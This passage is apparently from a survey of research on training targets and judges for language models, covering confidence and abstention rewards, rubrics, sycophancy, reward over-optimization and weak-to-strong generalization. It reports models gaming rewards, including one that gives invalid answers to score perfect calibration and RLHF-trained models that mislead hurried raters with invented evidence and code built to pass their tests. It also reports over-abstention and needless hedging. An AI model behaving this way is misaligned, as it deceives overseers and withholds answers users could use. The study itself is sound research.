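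Raters' preferences are also an imperfect guide to truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models did somewhat better than GPT-3 models of the same size, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge from the new training target, because they had told the raters to reward humility.

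### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the target without adding any human answers or rankings. Their model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 at the same confidence and −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

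Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the best confidence to report is the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50 per cent chance earns 0.25.

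A common alternative, which replaces the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, lacks this second property. For any given answer, the model still earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly. But an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given with honest confidence, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore earns more by deliberately answering wrongly when its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

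Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the squared error, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not collapse like this, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than with the squared error.

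For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. One run used a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and another used the confidence reward. They trained a second pair of models on mathematical problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

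| Test | Measure | Before training | Plain reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
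| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved calibration, though the improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar datasets. A model can get a low calibration error by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so it also matters whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On a measure of this where guessing scores 0.5, the model trained with the plain reward scored 0.50 on HotpotQA and the model trained with the new reward scored 0.69.

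The second model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainties before stating a confidence, which might have explained its better calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the plain-reward model for the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they had the second model skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change in reward.

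The plain-reward model had not been trained to state a confidence, and the researchers got one from it by adding a sentence to the end of its output. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the plain reward removed the model's information about its own errors. A classifier given this model's solutions could predict which were right with a calibration error of 0.07, so the information was available. The plain reward gave no credit for reporting it, as the claim about the training target would predict. The size of the effect varies. In Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the confidence reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

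Under this reward, abstaining is never better than an honest attempt, because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while the attempt earns p². So the user has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports further runs of the method. A Qwen model still abstained on 12.8 per cent of HotpotQA questions, but abstention was 4.3 per cent or less in every other combination of model and dataset.

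### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other experiments score abstaining above a wrong answer, usually by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the confidence threshold fixed at one half. *TruthRL* (2025) trained models this way and found that they kept abstaining on some questions, whereas models trained with the plain reward soon almost stopped abstaining.

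*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, using Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The reward it proposes depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt is right, both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. Early in training, the researchers used the plain reward for part of the data so that the model would not give up on questions it could learn to answer. The last two columns of the table apply the threshold rule to the paper's percentages, with penalties of 1 and 3 for a wrong answer.

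| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt allows abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Plain reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Each reward is best under a different scoring rule. The plain reward gives the most right answers, KARL scores highest when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and the three-valued reward scores highest when a wrong answer loses three times as many. Gao and colleagues describe their method as keeping accuracy high, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with the plain reward, KARL gave 27.0 fewer wrong answers and 13.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Abstaining at random would have removed about 35 right answers for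 the same reduction in wrong ones, so the model chose which questions to leave unanswered better than chance, but not very precisely.

A model that learns to abstain may still be able to give some of the answers it withholds. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with half credit for abstaining, then told it never to abstain. Its accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for a model trained with the plain reward. The half credit had changed when the model answered but barely reduced its ability to answer correctly.

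How many right answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on the reward for abstaining, as Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found on multiple-choice medical questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. If abstaining earns r, a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. With r at −0.5 the threshold is 25 per cent, the same as the chance of guessing right among four options, and neither of their two models abstained. With r at 0.3 the threshold is 65 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 then abstained on 41 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent while its right answers fell from 67.5 to 48.0 per cent. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

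On open-ended mathematical problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39 per cent of the problems, but it solved only 35 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a version without the fine-tuning. The random replacements had taught it to abstain whether or not it could solve a problem.

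A fixed reward trains the model for only one threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, wanted one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. Wu and colleagues had already tried using the threshold rule as the reward, but their model behaved almost identically at every threshold. He, He and colleagues traced this failure to the optimizer.

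The optimizer, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are wrong and six abstain. An abstention has a reward of 0, and a wrong answer has a reward of −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. The average reward is then −0.25 at the lower threshold and −2.25 at the higher one, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 3.90. After the division, each wrong attempt scores −1.73 and each abstention 0.58 at both thresholds, so the ninefold larger penalty has no effect on the scores. The same is true of every group with only two kinds of outcome, and most groups had only one or two kinds.

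The same division helps to explain why some of the models Gao and colleagues trained soon abstained on nearly everything. When every attempt in a group is either wrong or an abstention, any reward that scores abstaining above a wrong answer gives the same push towards abstaining, however small the difference between the two scores. Such groups are common early in training. With the three-valued reward, Qwen2.5 abstained on 83 per cent of Natural Questions.

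He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. This scaling does not affect whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to respond to the threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19 to 49 per cent and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, averaged over eight tests. That accuracy was still below the 90 per cent required by the highest threshold.

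Wu's reward was a sound target and a program marked the answers, so the failure came from optimization. A disappointing result from a new target may therefore be weak evidence about the target itself. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried four versions of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and found no consistent gain from changing how the reward used the threshold. But each run had only 504 training questions.

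They did better by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component, on 2,000 questions, to decide which of its answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model answered 30.9 per cent of questions with this selector, compared with 20.2 per cent with a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The share of those answers that were wrong was also lower, at 14.5 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. On a different set of questions, the selector still scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

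### Targets written as checklists and rubrics

A program can check a date or a sum, but most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. One way to train on them is to break the target into smaller requirements. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer fails. Others cover sound reasoning and optional extras, and "pitfalls" describe common mistakes. How well an answer meets the criteria then determines its reward in reinforcement learning.

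*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives a checklist of requirements from the user's instruction. Each requirement should be objective and concern only one aspect of the answer, because rewarding a bad answer does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. A language model that saw only the instruction wrote more natural checklists, while one that also saw several candidate answers wrote more objective and better separated requirements.

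In early training runs with such a list, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. For example, if a user asks for a letter of complaint that is polite and mentions the order number, a description of such a letter can seem to satisfy both requirements. The list left out the requirement to write the actual answer because it was so obvious that nobody thought to include it. An earlier project had a similar problem and added three hand-picked instructions to every reward.

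*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that one group combined exact checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions and got better results than with either alone. Rubrics can also improve on exact checks where both are possible. Checking only the final answer lets through correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, so another group wrote rubrics for mathematics that penalize the faulty steps.

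The gains from checklists support the claim about the training target less directly than the confidence rewards do, because a checklist both changes the target and makes answers easier to grade. A grader can judge "mentions the order number" more reliably than "is a good letter". To separate the two effects, researchers would need graders that were equally reliable with and without the checklist.

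### Labels from the model's own judgement

If a pretrained model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones, researchers should be able to train it on its own judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tries this with a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that agree with one another, so that the model can predict each one from the rest.

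The version for large datasets uses no human labels. The model first labels every example, for instance by judging whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. These labels may contradict each other, as when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. A program repairs the contradictions by keeping the most probable consistent labels. The researchers then divide the examples into several parts. For each part, they train a copy of the model on the labels from all the other parts and use it to relabel that part. They repair the contradictions again, train the model on the combined labels and repeat the whole procedure.

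*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on true labels. Its explanation is that fine-tuning a large model on a limited set of labels can fit their peculiarities, while requiring coherence favours labels that are simple given everything the model learned in pretraining. It calls the whole process semi-supervised because the model had already seen a vast amount of human text in pretraining.

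The method can only find distinctions that the pretrained model already makes. Suppose a teacher prefers essays that end with a question. Nothing in the essays identifies this as the standard, so the model would probably sort them by general quality instead, and its labels would still be coherent. The unsupervised probes that Farquhar and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Coherence also doesn't protect against widespread misconceptions, since false beliefs can support one another as well as true ones do.

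Where the method matches true labels, it is among the best evidence that a model already contains the information needed to identify good answers. But the tests mostly involve judging given answers rather than writing new ones.

### How little training is enough

If post-training mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, a small amount of it should have a large effect. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

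The researchers' evidence was an assistant, named LIMA like the paper, that they had fine-tuned on a small set of carefully chosen examples. People tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as much data, and to a lesser extent to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They rated its answers at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58 per cent of cases. GPT-4's answers were better overall, but when GPT-4 acted as judge, it chose LIMA's answer over its own 19 per cent of the time.

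*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used no further training. It reports that, with three fixed examples and a set of general instructions placed before every question, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B gave better answers than the assistants made from them by fine-tuning and RLHF. Wentworth had complained that GPT-3 users needed to find the right opening, but here the same opening worked for a wide range of questions.

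*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) is one of the replies to that hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) summarises the critics' main objection, which is that performance on many tasks keeps improving until the model has had a substantial amount of post-training. A few examples may be enough to make an answer look right to a rater without making the model as good as it could become at mathematics or code.

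*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar division. The researchers isolated the superficial part of post-training's changes and added only that part to the base model. This was enough to reproduce the post-trained assistant's safe and non-toxic replies. On mathematical word problems and TruthfulQA, the base model improved but remained worse than the assistant.

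The dispute is partly about words, because the original hypothesis defines neither "knowledge" nor "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* therefore measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model, where the program may contain prompts, examples or changes to the model's parameters. In tests on SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretrained models could already reach strong performance, but post-training made the necessary programs far shorter. Both sides are partly right on this measure, since the ability was present after pretraining but getting at it took more than a change of style.

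Post-training can also make a model worse at using the information it represents. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and intervened in their internal workings to find where they had changed. The representation of a text largely survived, but the model used it differently when answering a question about the text, and its judgements became less accurate. Part of the cause was in the early layers, so the change was not only in how the model phrased its reply. This fits the view that models contain more knowledge than their training lets them express. However, like the measurements of GPT-4's calibration, the study compares whole stages of training, so the training target may not have caused the decline.

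### Whether the new target brought new information

The main objection to all these experiments is that a new target usually brings new information. If a model improves after training on expert answers, it may have learned facts or skills from the experts. The training would then have removed a capability limit, even though it seemed to correct the target. This objection applies to InstructGPT and also to LIMA, although LIMA's small set of examples can add only a limited amount of information. It applies more strongly to rubrics, because an essential item may state a fact that the model lacked. A checklist based on the instruction alone adds less information, but the model that writes it may know more than the model being trained. Having the model being trained write its own checklists would remove that difference.

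The confidence reward of Damani and colleagues largely avoids the problem. Their two runs used the same questions and the same marks for right and wrong answers, and the new reward combined those marks with a confidence number that the model itself supplied. Gao and colleagues also derived the rewards they compared from one set of marks, as did He and colleagues in the runs where they varied the threshold. Internal coherence maximization uses no human labels, though its rules about contradictions contain a little human knowledge.

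Prompting experiments are stricter still, because the model is not trained between the two conditions. *I-CALM* (2026) states in the prompt what the model will gain or lose by answering or abstaining. Kalai and colleagues did much the same in their SimpleQA experiment. But a model that ignores a rule in its prompt might still learn to follow it through training, so failure in a prompting test is not evidence that a new training target would fail.

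The experiments that best control for information mostly improved calibration and abstention. Damani and colleagues' models were no more accurate on the tasks they were trained for when trained with the confidence reward than with the plain one. So for short factual answers, a mis-specified target explains much of the models' unjustified confidence but few of their failures to give the right answer.

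Helpfulness is harder to test in this way, because there is usually no exact score from which to compute two different rewards. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* comes closest to such a test, with its three fixed examples. These cannot have contained the answers to the test questions, so apart from a style to copy, whatever made the new answers better must already have been in the base model.

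## Experiments that change who or what judges the answers

Where no exact score exists, training depends on a judge, which may rank a worse answer higher because the criterion is wrong or because it misapplies a good one. To find out which, developers can ask experts with ample time to apply the same criterion to the same answers. If the experts rank the answers differently, the judge misapplied the criterion, but if they also rank the worse answer higher, the criterion itself is wrong.

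In the invented test of 100 questions, experts applying the written rule would restore the credit for the 10 right answers that the agreeable evaluator had marked down. They would still give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess, because the rule requires it.

The test needs an independent way to tell which answer is worse, such as an established fact. It also needs a specific criterion for judging the answers. If developers only ask people which answer they like better, a vote for a flattering answer may accurately report their preference, and the fault then lies in the developers' choice of question.

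### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. The statistical model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

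No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favored truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues had people choose between a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake and one that corrected it, people tended to prefer the correction, though not reliably.

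Researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They sampled several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, then repeated this after adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. The answers chosen with the request were more truthful. The reward model could therefore detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores showed, which suggests that the problem lay more in what it had learned to reward than in its ability to judge.

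Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers that varied in assertiveness and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. In their overall preferences, people also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Assertiveness even distorted how they marked errors. An answer's tone doesn't change whether it contains a factual error, so in marking these errors the raters were clearly applying a sound criterion badly.

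Agreement is harder to classify because the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It examines three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website who compare two models' answers, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

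| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim by the user | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters choose whichever answer they prefer, so a developer who trains on their votes has arguably chosen a poor criterion rather than poor judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that the instructions to raters matter, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions because the datasets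 also differ in their users and questions.

### Training against an imperfect judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how training against an imperfect judge affects true quality. They needed a true judge they could consult as often as they liked, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in that role and called it the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

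They used reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. They measured how far each method had moved the assistant from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

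The gold score rose and then fell. Its gain over the starting point, R, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. A larger α makes the early gains bigger, and a larger β makes them run out sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain reaches 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and disappears at 5. Halving β doubles both the highest gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

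The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With larger proxies, β fell smoothly, so over-optimization set in later and the best achievable score was higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size. The size of the assistant mattered less. An assistant with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than a smaller one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

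Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good in itself. Optimization would then produce answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better.

The gold model defined true quality and labelled every pair, so neither a bad criterion nor careless raters could have caused the fall. The proxies had learned the criterion imperfectly from correct labels, which counts here as a pure evaluator error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, so it cannot show how large the proxies' errors are compared with the raters'.

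Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. A quadratic curve in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

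Gao and colleagues had found no equally neat rule for the amount of preference data, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons.

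Aouad and colleagues prove that the same rule holds when raters make random mistakes, provided raters are still more likely to choose the better answer and err most often when the two answers are close in quality. With enough comparisons, these mistakes average out. More comparisons would not correct a preference for agreement or a confident tone if most raters share it, because each new comparison repeats the same error.

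### Whether models learn to mislead raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to carrying out the expert test with human raters. The criterion was whether an answer was correct. In one task, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right, while the reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the other task, raters had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests. The reference was a much larger set of tests.

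The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried one reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests. In the table, "false approvals" is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated this share only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

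| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater errors, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. When answering questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. On programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests but failed the full tests. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled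 raters far less often.

Even before training, the raters misjudged more than 40 per cent of the answers to questions, when they would have misjudged half by guessing. That is a large evaluator error under the expert test.

The effect of training is less certain. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the model received only a short opening excerpt of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of these excerpts lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

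Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it did not fall as it had in their replication of the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not everything that went wrong in the original run. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, since human evaluators often work without the full text too.

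Without the passage, the model could not find most of the right answers, so its failure to become more accurate is weak evidence about the evaluator. The rise in false approvals was measured separately, with people who did have the passage, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that measurement. It shows that a model that has had little to learn except persuasion can mislead hurried raters, but not that RLHF usually produces such a model. The programming result has a milder form of the same problem, because the training cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text.

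### Reward models and language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most of the scores in training come from reward models or from language models that act as judges. Developers commonly test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the better of two answers, but this test may not predict how well the model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of this kind, tended to give worse results after RLHF. The work of Gao and colleagues suggests a possible reason, which is that a judge can do well on ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that optimization produces.

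Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test that uses new prompts written by people. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and their scores correlated strongly with how useful they were in practice. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new test has 1,865 cases covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, and in most of them the judge must pick one good answer from four.

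Part of the 20-point drop must come from the extra options. If a judge recognises the good answer 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, it scores 90 per cent with two options and 85 per cent with four. If it instead has an independent 90 per cent chance of preferring the good answer to each bad one, it picks the good answer from four options only 73 per cent of the time. The extra options alone could therefore account for 5 to 17 points, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed.

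Length is a common example of a superficial feature that wins high scores. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and others in which a reward model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website led an assistant to write longer and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models relied more on length, and that correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization.

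Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a subtler fault, in which a language model turns a worthy aim such as empathy into grading rules that favour agreement. They searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

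That is a small effect, given that the researchers chose the values to produce it. The criterion is also at least partly at fault, because an expert who faithfully followed a rubric that gave support more weight than correction might well choose the same answers. Replacing the judge would then improve the answers less than rewriting the rubric.

### Help for the evaluator

A critique written by a language model can help raters apply the same criterion by giving them a list of possible faults to check. In Wen and colleagues' question task, one such fault might be that a quotation does not appear in the passage. The rater could confirm this with a quick search instead of reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

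Saunders and others (2022) and McAleese and others (2024) developed critiques of this kind. Other researchers have had models break a task into parts, write tests for a program, or debate each other in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders and others tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but most researchers working on ways to assist raters have not. These errors matter most here because training against a judge removes the mistakes the judge can see and leaves the others.

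A critique can also mislead, because models often criticize correct work, as they did when revising their own answers in materials science. Critiques could therefore reduce the number of wrong answers that raters approve but increase their total mistakes. To show that critiques improve judgement, an experiment would also have to count the right answers that raters reject, and then train assistants on ratings made with and without critiques.

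### Learning from a weaker judge

Another approach accepts that the judge is weak and asks whether a stronger model can learn more from it than the judge itself knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with base models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, errors included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. The share of the performance gap recovered is

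(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes and all, would recover none.

Burns and colleagues argued that such a student might do well because the supervisor does not need to teach it anything new. If the large model already represents the difference between good and bad answers, even unreliable labels may be enough to show which distinction the trainers want. This is another form of the claim that a mis-specified training target is the main limit on answer quality.

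The argument held up well on 22 sets of ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25 per cent, but nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a training term that rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

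Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred. It usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the raters' preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points, possibly by making differences in quality more prominent in the student's activations. The figure reached 30 to 40 per cent only when the researchers also used the correct labels to decide when to stop training, which a developer without those labels could not do.

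Of these tasks, reward modelling matters most for assistants because it supplies the scores that RLHF optimizes. The poor result may mean that models have learned much less about what makes an answer good than about whether a review is positive. If so, the claim that the training target is the main limit is weakest for open-ended answers, and better evaluators would bring large gains there. Alternatively, the result may reflect the "correct" labels, which were human preferences and so included a liking for agreement and assertive wording. A student model cannot infer that liking from what it has learned about quality in general, so it could fail to close part of the performance gap and still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Comparing the student's choices with those of experts who had ample time would help to decide between these explanations, but Burns and colleagues did not do this.

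The results on language tasks may also be too optimistic. Pretraining text contains many human examples of such tasks, and a small model's mistakes may be harder for a student to copy than a person's, because pretraining trains the student to predict what people write. On an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student.

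*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also advises against training the student for too long. Burns and colleagues had found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first during training, then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still measures progress by the share of the gap recovered, so its results can be compared with the earlier ones, but the same question remains about what the ceiling represents.

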